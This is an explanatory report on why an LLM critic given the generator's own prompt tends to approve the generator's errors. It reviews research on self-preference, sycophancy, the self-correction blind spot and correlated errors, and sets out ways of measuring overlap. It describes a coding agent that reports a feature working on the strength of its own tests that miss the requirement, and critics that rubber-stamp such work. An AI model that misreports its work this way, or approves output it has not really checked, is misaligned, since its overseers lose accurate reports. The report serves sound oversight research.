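# Correlated errors between a generator and a same-prompt critic, and adversarial critic prompts as a remedy

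## What a critic is, and what it can share with the generator

In software built on large language models, a critic is a model call that reviews the output of another model call, the generator. A model call is one request to a model, consisting of the text the model reads and the text it writes back. The generator writes an answer, code or a plan of action. The critic returns a list of errors or a verdict, and the system then accepts the work, sends it back for another attempt or hands it to a person. A single model often fills both roles.

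Anthropic describes such a loop in an engineering post. A generator agent, a model that works step by step with tools such as a file editor, builds a web application. An evaluator agent then opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and grades it on several criteria. If any grade falls below a fixed minimum, the generator gets detailed feedback and tries again. The engineer who built the loop considered the evaluator a poor tester at first, because it would find a real problem, reason that it was minor, and approve the work.

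The running example is an invented case in which a shop asks a coding agent to implement a rule that customers may return an item within 30 days of receiving it. The agent assumes the 30 days start on the order date and writes a function that compares that date with today's. It then writes two tests, which check that an order placed 10 days ago can be returned and that one placed 31 days ago cannot. Both tests pass, and the agent reports that the return window works. A critic with the same instructions, plus a request to check the result, finds tidy code and passing tests and approves both. A customer whose parcel took a week to arrive then tries to return it 33 days after ordering and is refused, although she has had it for only 26 days.

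Real coding agents fail in this way fairly often. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) had ten agents build software features in stages, on 73 tasks drawn from real projects' histories, and scored every stage with tests that the agents never saw. The agents failed the hidden tests for new behaviour in 1,304 stages. In 239 of these, the agent's own checks covered every stated acceptance criterion and passed, and the stage was either the first of its task or came directly after one that had passed. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54.4% of the 239. In a sample of 60 such stages, a specification stated the first failed expectation outright in 34 and implied it in another 12, so vague requirements do not excuse most of these failures. The study shows how misreadings get past an agent's own tests, but it included no separate critic, so it does not show how many a reviewer would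 have caught.

Tests go wrong along with the code partly because the model sees the code when it writes them. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models and had the models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code exposed about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone. Both figures are low partly because the study excluded any fault that more than half of the benchmark's own tests would expose. When a model was shown the faulty code, adding the task description made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the models treated the code as the specification.

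### Four things the two can share

**The weights** are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to a text. Two calls to the same model use the same weights, so whatever led the generator to count from the order date can lead the critic to do the same.

The critic can share the generator's **instructions**, which include the task description, any standing rules and any grading criteria. If the heading on the shop's ticket is "30-day return window for orders", it nudges both calls towards the wrong date. In Anthropic's web design experiments, the engineer put the same four grading criteria into the generator's and evaluator's prompts. But shared instructions are also useful, because without the shop's rule a critic cannot recognise the error. A return window that runs from the order date is an ordinary policy.

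The **conversation** is everything the generator read and wrote while producing its result, including the files it opened, the plans it dropped and its choice of the order date. A critic that works in the same conversation starts with that choice already made.

**The generator's own account of its work**, including summaries, code comments and descriptions of a change, can reach a critic that never sees the conversation. A description that reads "adds the 30-day window, counted from the order date as specified" passes the generator's misreading on to the critic. Tests are part of the work under review, but they also show the critic how the generator understood the requirement.

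Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, uses a slightly different division. Song calls a reviewer independent in context if it has no access to the generator's conversation, and independent in model if it is a different model. Withholding the original request is a separate restriction, and the three correspond to the conversation, the weights and the instructions. Song adds temporal independence (the reviewer has no memory of earlier review rounds) and structural independence (the reviewer is not subordinate to the generator), which concern how the review is organised. The scheme has no separate category for the generator's account, but it should, because a developer can start a new session and still paste the generator's summary into it.

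The common arrangements differ as follows.

| Arrangement | Weights | Instructions | Conversation | Generator's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, asked to check in the same conversation | shared | shared | shared | shared |
| Same model, new session, gets the task and the work | shared | shared | separate | whatever comes with the work |
| Same model, new session, gets the work alone | shared | withheld | separate | whatever comes with the work |
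| Different model, gets the task and the work | different | shared | separate | whatever comes with the work |

It is hard to change one thing a critic shares with the generator and nothing else. Song points out that a different reviewer model also differs in ability, so if it finds more errors, its independence may not be the reason. Different developers may also have trained their models on much the same text.

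### Two meanings of "same prompt"

"Prompt" can mean the instructions someone wrote for the model, or the whole text that goes into a model call, including the earlier conversation. "The critic has the same prompt" could therefore mean that the critic works from the generator's instructions, possibly in a new session, or that the request for a review is the next message in the generator's own session.

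A critic can start in a new session and still see the original request, so these two conditions are separate, but they are easy to mix up. Song compared two reviewers in new sessions, one that received the original request and one that received only the finished work. The first version of the paper mislabelled both, marking the reviewer with the request as lacking a fresh context and the other as having the full information. Song found that the labels didn't match the experiment code and corrected them.

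In this report, a "same-prompt critic" is a critic that works from the generator's own instructions, with at most a neutral request to check the result. It may or may not also have the conversation. A critic that has it works in a "shared conversation", and one that starts in a new session without it works in a "fresh context".

A critic can also share more or less of the generator's conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate a piece of work in the same reply that produced it, in the next turn, or in a new context where the work was presented as a user's message. They were looking for self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate the same work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

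### Detection, misses and false alarms

Suppose a critic reviews 200 pieces of code, of which 50 are wrong and 150 are correct. It flags 30 of the wrong ones, so its **detection rate**, the share of wrong outputs it flags, is 60%. The other 20 are **misses**. It also flags 15 of the correct ones, so its **false-alarm rate**, the share of correct outputs it flags, is 10%.

A critic with a low false-alarm rate can still raise many false objections. This critic's rate was 10%, but 15 of its 45 objections, or one in three, were false. That proportion would be higher if fewer of the outputs had been wrong. Neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone, because a critic can detect every error by objecting to everything, or avoid false alarms by approving everything. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) therefore reports, for each method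 of writing tests, both how often the tests fail correct code and how often they catch bugs.

The benefit of adding a second critic with the same two rates depends on how much its misses overlap with the first critic's. If the misses are unrelated, the second critic should catch about 12 of the 20 errors that got through, leaving 8. If they are identical, it catches none. Its overall detection rate is 60% either way. Someone paying for a second check needs to know its detection rate on the errors the first one missed, which can't be calculated from the two critics' separate scores. When the misses are identical, the second critic can do net harm, because it can add false alarms without catching any more errors.

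Quantity alone does not fix this. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) finds that when automatically generated tests tend to succeed and fail together, their detection rate levels off below 100% no matter how many are added. Passing one more test can also be weak evidence. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes an agent's change to Django, a Python web framework. A newly generated test failed on the old code and passed on the agent's version, as a good test should, but the change failed the official tests. The new test had covered only part of the required behaviour.

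A generator and its critic can overlap in the same way. Their errors are correlated when the two share errors more often than their separate error rates would predict. In the return-window example, the agent's tests and the critic both relied on the same reading of the rule, so the critic's approval added almost nothing to the tests. A critic might catch most of the date-handling mistakes that other programmers make but few of those its own model makes. When that model is also the generator, the critic's usefulness depends only on how well it catches the model's own mistakes.

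### The history of self-correction

In 2023 many researchers hoped that a model could act as its own critic. Methods such as Self-Refine, Reflexion and RCI had a model answer a question, comment on its answer and then revise it, and their reported gains were large. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the gains reported for Reflexion and RCI on reasoning tasks to the experimenters' use of the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When the correct answers were used this way, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without them, two rounds of revision lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy to 74.7% and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5 mostly kept its first answer, but when it changed one, it more often turned a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. Huang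 and colleagues also tried three wordings of the review request with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and none raised accuracy above that of the first answer.

Huang and colleagues attribute a gain reported for Self-Refine to a difference between the generator's instructions and the critic's. The task was to write text that used every concept on a list. The feedback prompt clearly asked for every concept, but the original instructions did not. When they put the requirement into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 on concept coverage, compared with the 67.0 reported for Self-Refine after correction. Adding the correction step lowered the score to 75.1.

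In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on self-correction and concluded that the difficulty lies in finding errors. Models could fix their answers when given reliable feedback, but in general tasks they could not produce that feedback themselves through prompting alone. Much earlier work had assumed that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that this held only where checking is exceptionally easy, as when a model is asked to name several politicians born in New York and can check each name separately. They also recommended that researchers measure error detection directly, as well as the quality of the final answer.

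These results come from the models of their time, and the percentages may not apply to current ones. Developers have since trained models to correct themselves, in particular by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. An addition to Kamoi and colleagues' survey names OpenAI's o1, from 2024, as an early example. Such reasoning models already deliberate before they answer, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) observes that a request to revise now comes on top of that deliberation. Some tasks also no longer need an outside critic. When Anthropic's engineer moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the evaluator became overhead on tasks that the newer model handled reliably alone, though it still helped on harder ones. This is one engineer's experience, without measured detection rates. Progress might not remove the problem, because stronger models may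 make fewer but "deeper" errors, which resist self-correction. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests this from a comparison of very few models, so it remains a conjecture.

Finding the error still looks like the hard part. Wang and colleagues tested agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, that each extended their own earlier code. In stages that followed a failed one, the agents missed the earlier error 94.9% of the time. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Nobody had told these agents that anything was wrong or asked them to check their earlier work, whereas even a same-prompt critic is asked to check for errors.

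## Why a critic with the same prompt tends to agree

A same-prompt critic can approve the generator's mistake for at least five reasons. The model may lack a fact, misread the task, repeat a faulty step, favour text that resembles its own, or tend to accept whatever it is given. Several reasons can apply at once, and an approval alone doesn't show which. But each leads to different failures, so experiments can partly separate them.

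### Missing knowledge

Suppose the shop's agent had read the return rule correctly and counted from the delivery date, but used a date function that counts both the first and the last day. If the model learned in training a wrong idea of how that function works, the critic has the same wrong idea because it runs on the same weights. It will approve the code however carefully it checks, and it should also approve the same mistake in another model's code. If missing knowledge causes the critic's misses, they should therefore depend on the task rather than on who wrote the code, and a critic should do worst on tasks it would itself fail.

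Both predictions have support. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had each of eleven models solve mathematical, factual and programming tasks, then judge its own answers against those of seven other models. When exactly one answer in a pair was correct, the models that solved more tasks also picked the correct answer more often. The correlation was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for code, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

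That result compares whole models. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked at individual questions that a judge had answered wrongly or less well than a rival. They measured how strongly the judge preferred its own inferior answer to the better one, then replaced its answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured again. The preference should mostly vanish after the swap if the judge favours its own work, but stay if the judge can't tell good answers from bad ones on that question. It mostly stayed. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of what earlier methods had counted as self-preference exceeded the level in the swapped pairs.

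So when a model gets a question wrong, it also judges answers to that question poorly, whoever wrote them. This doesn't prove that the model lacked a fact, since a judge can also have the facts and misuse them. Most of the judges were open models from before 2025, and the proportions may differ in current ones.

### A shared misreading of the task

In the original return-window example, the model had all the knowledge it needed but misread the rule. The critic misread it the same way. The code was correct under that reading, so a more careful inspection would only have confirmed that the two matched.

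If shared errors come from misreading the instructions, they should cluster where the instructions are ambiguous or misleading. A critic given a clearer statement of the requirement should then catch errors that the same model misses with the original wording. Clearer wording would not help a model that misunderstands the date function.

The evidence that a critic misses errors because it shares the generator's misreading of the task is indirect. The gain that Huang and colleagues traced to a clearer statement of the requirement is consistent with this explanation. So is Konstantinou and colleagues' work on tests written after faulty code, which suggests that a critic can pick up the generator's interpretation from the code even if its own instructions are clear. Neither study varied the interpretation while holding everything else fixed, so they don't show what share of a critic's misses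 comes from misreading.

### The same wrong step

A model can also have the right facts and interpret a rule correctly, but still make a mistake when applying it. For example, a shop's rule allows a return on day 30, but the agent writes a condition that accepts only returns made in fewer than 30 days. A careful critic might work out the condition before looking at the code. If it makes the same mistake, it will see that the two conditions match and take that as confirmation that the code is correct.

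A second attempt is less useful the more regularly the model makes the mistake. If the model gets this step wrong in one attempt out of ten, a fresh solution will disagree with the faulty code nine times out of ten, but if it gets the step wrong nine times out of ten, the fresh solution will usually repeat the fault. The average error rate over many tasks doesn't show this difference. Using a different model for the second attempt may not fully solve the problem, since Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes.

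More reasoning should help correct slips, at least those that come from haste, but it can also produce a longer justification of the same answer. Chen and colleagues found that judges preferred their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, and that models trained to reason at length showed this preference least. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison with their swapped answers as a control and found that reasoning reduced self-preference in some models but raised it in others, notably those of the Qwen family.

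### Preference for familiar text

**Self-preference** is a model's tendency to rate its own output above comparable work by others. If critics have this bias, they are likely to be more lenient towards their own model's work than towards equally faulty work from other sources, even when the work is unlabelled.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare their own summaries with those by the other models and by human writers. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better or worse, and self-preference rose and fell roughly in line with recognition. They also labelled each summary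 with its source and then swapped the labels. On one collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary falsely labelled as theirs. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either.

The explanation in Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, does not need recognition. It rests on **perplexity**, a measure of how predictable a text is to a particular model. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

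exp( −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N* ).

If a model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model writes by choosing tokens it rates as likely, so its own output tends to have low perplexity for it. Text by another author can also have low perplexity if it resembles what the model would have written.

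Wataoka and colleagues used conversations in which people had compared two models' replies. GPT-4, acting as a judge, agreed with people in 94.5% of cases when they preferred its own reply, but in only 42.5% when they preferred the other one. The proposed explanation is that judges favour text with lower perplexity, meaning text that is more predictable to them. The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they tested this on open models. Most of these favoured the reply with lower perplexity, several of them more strongly than people did, and for most it made little difference whether the judge had written that reply. If this explanation is right, a critic would rate leniently any text that is predictable to it, including a generator's output when the same model does both jobs.

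Neither study shows that the preference leads judges to accept wrong work, because a summary or a chat reply has no single correct answer. Chen and colleagues used tasks that do have one, and found that much of the self-preference was justified. When the strongest models preferred their own answer to a mathematics problem and only one of the two answers was correct, the correct one was their own more than 95% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was correct, Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest model in the test, still preferred its own in 86% of pairs in mathematics and 73% in factual questions. Stronger models made fewer errors overall, but tended to prefer their own wrong answers more often when they did make them.

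The swap by Roytburg and colleagues shows that these percentages overstate the role of authorship. In their version of the mathematics test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 54.1% probability of being better. The average was 20 percentage points lower for other models' wrong answers to the same questions, so more than half of the apparent favouritism was ordinary misjudgement. The remaining 20 points are a real preference, though this figure comes from only 20 questions. For several Llama models, the difference was zero or slightly negative.

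All these experiments ask a judge to choose between two answers, while a critic usually checks one piece of work against requirements. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) come closer to the critic's task in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their judges decided whether an output met a single criterion that left little room for misreading, such as containing no commas or passing a particular test, and a program determined the correct verdict. Self-preference was clearly weaker than in pairwise choices but still present. On a set of programming problems, eight of twelve judges were significantly more likely to wrongly report that code had passed a test when the code was their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made this error 1.8 times as often with its own code as with unrelated models' code, and GPT-5 about 20 times as often.

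The figure for GPT-5 is a ratio of two error rates, which can be very large when the denominator is small. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, and a judge that wrongly passed 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would have a ratio of 20. The failures also differ in difficulty, because a strong model fails mainly on hard problems while the weaker models in the comparison fail on easy ones too. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but their ratio doesn't compare GPT-5's failures with equally hard ones from other models. Part of GPT-5's ratio may therefore reflect missing knowledge or a repeated wrong step. For someone building a critic, the cause matters less than the fact that GPT-5 was far worse at spotting failures in its own code than in other models' code.

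### A habit of agreeing

Developers train chat models partly on human ratings, and people may rate a reply more highly when it agrees with them. A model can learn from these ratings to accept what a message states or implies, a tendency known as sycophancy. The prompt "Please check that this is correct" implies that the work is probably correct, and a sycophantic critic accepts this.

This cause makes the distinctive prediction that the critic will lean toward whatever answer the question suggests. It will tend to say yes when asked whether code is right and to find a fault when asked what is wrong with the same code, no matter who wrote it. The tendency to find faults when asked for them may explain why GPT-3.5 spoiled more answers than it corrected in Huang and colleagues' experiments, since a request for a review can hint that the answer is wrong. But it could equally be that the model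 was bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Some evidence also suggests that models don't automatically agree with everything they read. In the experiments described next, they often corrected a false statement when it appeared in the user's message.

### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models overlook errors they are able to correct. It presents the same question and wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, in two ways. In one condition, both appear in the user's message, and the model replies. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the experimenter inserts the wrong answer at the start of the model's own reply and lets the model continue. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

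Tsui calls the gap the **self-correction blind spot** and defines it as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message),

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still arrives at the correct answer. A model that recovers from 60% of errors in the user's messages and 30% of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 50%. The tests included 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions with planted errors and 448 solutions in which a language model had made a genuine error. Over 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. In models trained to reason at length it was small, and sometimes negative.

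Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on errors in its own replies from 57% to 90%, about the level of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Briefly fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included error corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. In two small models, Tsui also measured how internal activity differed between errors in a user's message and errors in the model's own reply. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for a user's message made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies.

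A plausible explanation is that a model trained almost entirely on polished answers has had few chances to learn that a reply may change course halfway through. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in collections of example conversations that developers use for training. The median example contained none of these words in the ordinary collections, while the medians in two large collections written by reasoning models were 30 and 170.

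The 64.5% figure is easy to apply too broadly. Tsui did not ask the models for a review, so the figure measures whether a model interrupts itself, whereas even a same-prompt critic in a shared conversation is asked to review. Tsui also planted most of the errors, which was necessary to separate ability from failure to act but made many of them easy to correct. In a second test, Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, which Tsui treats as a lower bound on the errors they could have caught. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge, repeated a wrong step or again failed to act on what they knew.

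This figure suggests that changing the work's apparent author may not be enough to fix a critic. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes that reviewing in a new session removes the trigger for the blind spot, but it did not measure the blind spot directly. Khullar and colleagues' work on self-attribution bias, which uses explicit ratings, is closer to what a critic does.

The result for "Wait" comes only from items that contained an error, so it cannot show how often the word would make a model abandon a correct answer.

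### What agreement costs

It seems desirable for a model to apply the same standards when it reviews its work as when it produces it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how consistently models do this and whether the more consistent ones are safer. Ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each produced something with a specified property and then judged, in response to a separate prompt, whether the result had that property. For instance, a model might write an example of a legal concept and then decide whether the example is valid. The tests were of twelve kinds and covered 491 concepts, with 3,951 test instances in total.

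The researchers corrected the scores for chance, so that 0 means guessing and 1 means complete agreement. On a yes-or-no test, a score of 0.6 corresponds to agreement in 80% of cases. Averages over the ten models varied widely:

| What the model was told to produce | Agreement when it judged the result |
|---|---|
| A valid example of a concept | 0.89 |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | 0.79 |
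| A correct answer with correct reasoning | 0.66 |
| A correct answer with wrong reasoning | 0.58 |
| A correct answer with incomplete reasoning | −0.08 |

In the second row, agreement means that the model confirmed its own answer was wrong, which it did in about nine cases out of ten. Models can therefore usually recognise an error they made on purpose. They had to know the right answer to avoid it, whereas a generator that makes a real mistake often doesn't know it. Asking a model to plant errors in its own work and then find them would therefore overstate its ability as a critic.

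In the last row, models told to leave out a necessary step confirmed the omission less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Either they had not left anything out or they did not notice what was missing. If they did not notice, a critic that reads an incomplete argument may be filling in the missing step.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared agreement with a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. For each model and medical concept, they calculated how often the model reproduced these mistakes. Across 440 such combinations, higher agreement was associated with more mistakes after controlling for the model's score on ordinary medical exam questions (coefficient 1.116, *p* = 0.036). A model scoring 0.1 higher on agreement had about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake. The researchers call this the consistency dilemma, because the agreement that makes a model's second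 pass predictable was also associated with more errors.

The association holds between models but not within one. After Mancoridis and Hitzig controlled for overall differences between the ten models, the coefficient fell to 0.147 and was no longer distinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.66). A developer therefore can't use a model's agreement on a concept to judge whether that concept is risky. The association also weakened considerably when they left out the test on incomplete reasoning. In that test, a high score means that the model confirmed the gap in its own argument, which is hard to describe as rubber-stamping. They also acknowledge that they did not fully separate consistent use of a concept from a general tendency to say yes.

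The study does support two narrower conclusions, that a critic's agreement with its generator is not evidence that the work is right, and that choosing the model that agrees with itself most may not make a system safer. Repeating the check also adds little, because the result usually stays the same. Across 200 of the tests, each run five times, an average of 92% of runs gave the test's most common result.

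### What a change of wording could reach

These causes suggest that adversarial prompts have a limit, though this needs testing. New instructions can change what a critic looks for, but they can't supply a fact that is in neither the model nor the prompt. If the model is wrong about how the date function counts days, a critic should miss the error whether it is told to "find the bug" or "check this code". The adversarial prompt might even lead it to object to a harmless line instead.

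A shared misreading looks easier to correct by changing the critic's prompt. The prompt could tell the critic to list other possible readings of "within 30 days" before it sees the code, and one of them would probably be 30 days from delivery. A different prompt should also reduce the habit of agreeing, since part of that habit comes from how the request is phrased, though the critic would then probably object to more correct work. It may also catch some repeated reasoning errors, for instance by having the critic test the code with a day 30 case instead of deriving the condition again. It should help less with errors the model makes however it approaches the problem.

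It is less clear whether changing the critic's prompt would reduce its preference for familiar text. A new instruction doesn't change the text under review, so the text stays about as predictable to the model, but a list of specific checks might give style less influence on the verdict.

An experiment could test this inference by sorting real errors into two groups by cause, then running a neutral and an adversarial critic prompt on all of them. The first group would contain errors that the model still makes over several fresh attempts when the task is restated clearly. The second would contain errors that a clearer statement of the task would have prevented. If the inference is right, the adversarial prompt should catch few more errors than the neutral one in the first group and noticeably more in the second.

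## Measuring how many errors the two share

A builder can measure how many errors the generator and critic share before writing any critic prompt. The generator first attempts a set of tasks that have known answers or tests to check solutions. The critic's configuration then attempts the same tasks in a fresh context, using the model, settings and task instructions the critic will have, but with nothing to review. On tasks that both get wrong, the critic would probably miss the generator's error, because a model that gets a question wrong also tends to judge other answers to it poorly.

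### Overlap on the same tasks

Let p_g be the share of tasks the generator gets wrong, p_c the share the critic's configuration gets wrong, and p_gc the share both get wrong. If their errors were unrelated, p_gc would be about p_g·p_c. The correlation φ (phi) measures how far the overlap exceeds that:

φ = (p_gc − p_g·p_c) / √(p_g(1−p_g)·p_c(1−p_c))

φ is 0 when the two fail together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same tasks. Suppose each gets 20% of the tasks wrong, and both fail on the same 14%. If their errors were independent, both would fail on only 4%, so φ = (0.14 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.625. The critic's configuration fails on 70% of the tasks the generator gets wrong, so its 80% overall accuracy greatly overstates how useful it would be as a critic.

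Any report of φ should also give the 70% figure, which is p_gc / p_g, because φ can't reach 1 when the two error rates differ. If the critic's configuration failed on only 5% of tasks, and the generator failed on all of those too, φ would be 0.46. When the generator and critic are the same model, the second attempt must be a fresh sample, because with randomness switched off it mostly repeats the first, and φ comes out near 1 on any set of tasks.

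φ counts two different wrong answers as a shared failure. In the return-window example, a critic that wrongly counted from the shipping date would still object to code that counts from the order date. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models agreed in 60% of such cases on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Combined with the earlier example, an agreement rate of 60% would mean that the critic's configuration reproduces 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of the generator's errors exactly.

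Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. The researchers also had models grade other models by comparing answers with their own. Each judge underrated models stronger than itself. It overrated weaker ones because it marked shared mistakes as correct. Random choice may be too low a baseline for agreement, though, because some wrong options are close to the right answer, and any model that can partly work out the question would tend to pick them.

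Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an older measure called error consistency. It takes the share of tasks on which two models are both right or both wrong, and compares it with the share expected if their errors were unrelated:

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In the example, the generator and critic are both right on 74% of tasks and both wrong on 14%, so the observed value is 0.88. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the result is 0.625, the same as φ. The two measures are always equal when the error rates are the same.

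Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), has the same form but counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. Observed agreement on a question is calculated by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding the products. If no probabilities are available, the chosen option counts as 1 and the others as 0. The formula for expected agreement assumes that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose the example's tasks are four-option questions and the two models give the same wrong answer in 60% of their joint failures. Observed agreement is then 0.74 + 0.14 × 0.60 = 0.824, expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653, and CAPA is about 0.49.

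Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% compared with 41%). In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These results are correlational, and showing that similarity causes the leniency would require making a model less similar without making it less able, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

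Newer models also share errors. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested fifteen, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average φ of 0.46 on a mixture of subjects and 0.38 on a harder test. The correlation was only slightly higher between models from the same developer than between models from different developers. When more than two models are combined, it is also necessary to count directly how often all of them fail, because pairwise averages can't determine this. In a pool of 67 models, all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%.

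Solving a task is different from reviewing a solution. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested both in six open models that answer questions about medical images. When the models retried questions they had answered wrongly, without seeing their earlier answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases. When they checked their wrong answers in a fresh context, they accepted 71.0% of them on average. These averages don't show whether the models accepted the same errors they repeated.

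Jin and colleagues also had each model check the wrong answers of all six, without saying who wrote them. They adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each generator's errors were, and found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At these ratios, a model that accepted half of the others' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own. As in Roytburg and colleagues' experiments, some of this difference may arise because a model's own errors are often on questions it can't answer, where it might accept a wrong answer whoever wrote it.

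φ can therefore warn a builder early that the critic is a poor match for the generator, but it can't help choose between critic prompts. It comes from the critic's attempts at the tasks, so it stays the same however the request for a review reads. For that choice, the critic has to review actual work.

### Why repeated reviews level off

One run of a critic may miss an error by chance, so running it again seems an easy way to catch more. Suppose that 40% of the generator's errors are invisible to the critic and that each run catches any other error half the time. One run then catches 30% of all errors. If b is the invisible share and q the chance of catching a visible error in one run, the share caught after k runs is

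(1 − b)(1 − (1 − q)^k).

Critics that each catch 30% but whose misses are unrelated would catch 1 − 0.7^k.

| Reviews | Same critic, repeated | Critics with unrelated misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 45% | 51% |
| 3 | 52.5% | 66% |
| 8 | 59.8% | 94% |

The repeated critic never catches more than 60% of the errors. Each run removes only errors the critic can detect, so the ones it can't detect make up a growing share of those left. Out of 100 errors, 70 remain after the first run, including 40 that the critic can't detect. After the third run, about 48 remain, including the same 40.

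The critic will catch some real errors in one review and miss them in another. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives each error its own probability α that the critic accepts it. The share of errors that survive k reviews is the average of α^k. This share falls more slowly than it would if every error had the average α, and it levels off at the share of errors with α = 1.

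Two runs on the same errors are enough to estimate how strongly the critic's misses repeat. In the example, each run misses 70% of the errors, so two unrelated runs would both miss 49%, but these two both miss 55%. The formula for φ then gives (0.55 − 0.49) / (0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.29. The ceiling is much harder to estimate. Han simulated one critic that could never catch a particular 10% of the errors and another that caught each of those errors 3% of the time. With five verdicts per error, the two critics looked almost the same, and Han could tell them apart only with fifty. Han has tested the method only on simulated data.

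Repeated runs also raise more false objections. Han calculates a case in which half the answers are correct and the system accepts only answers that every review approves. After one review, 69% of the accepted answers are correct. The share rises to about 79% after five reviews, then falls to 62% after twenty, because the later reviews reject correct answers at a higher rate than the remaining wrong ones.

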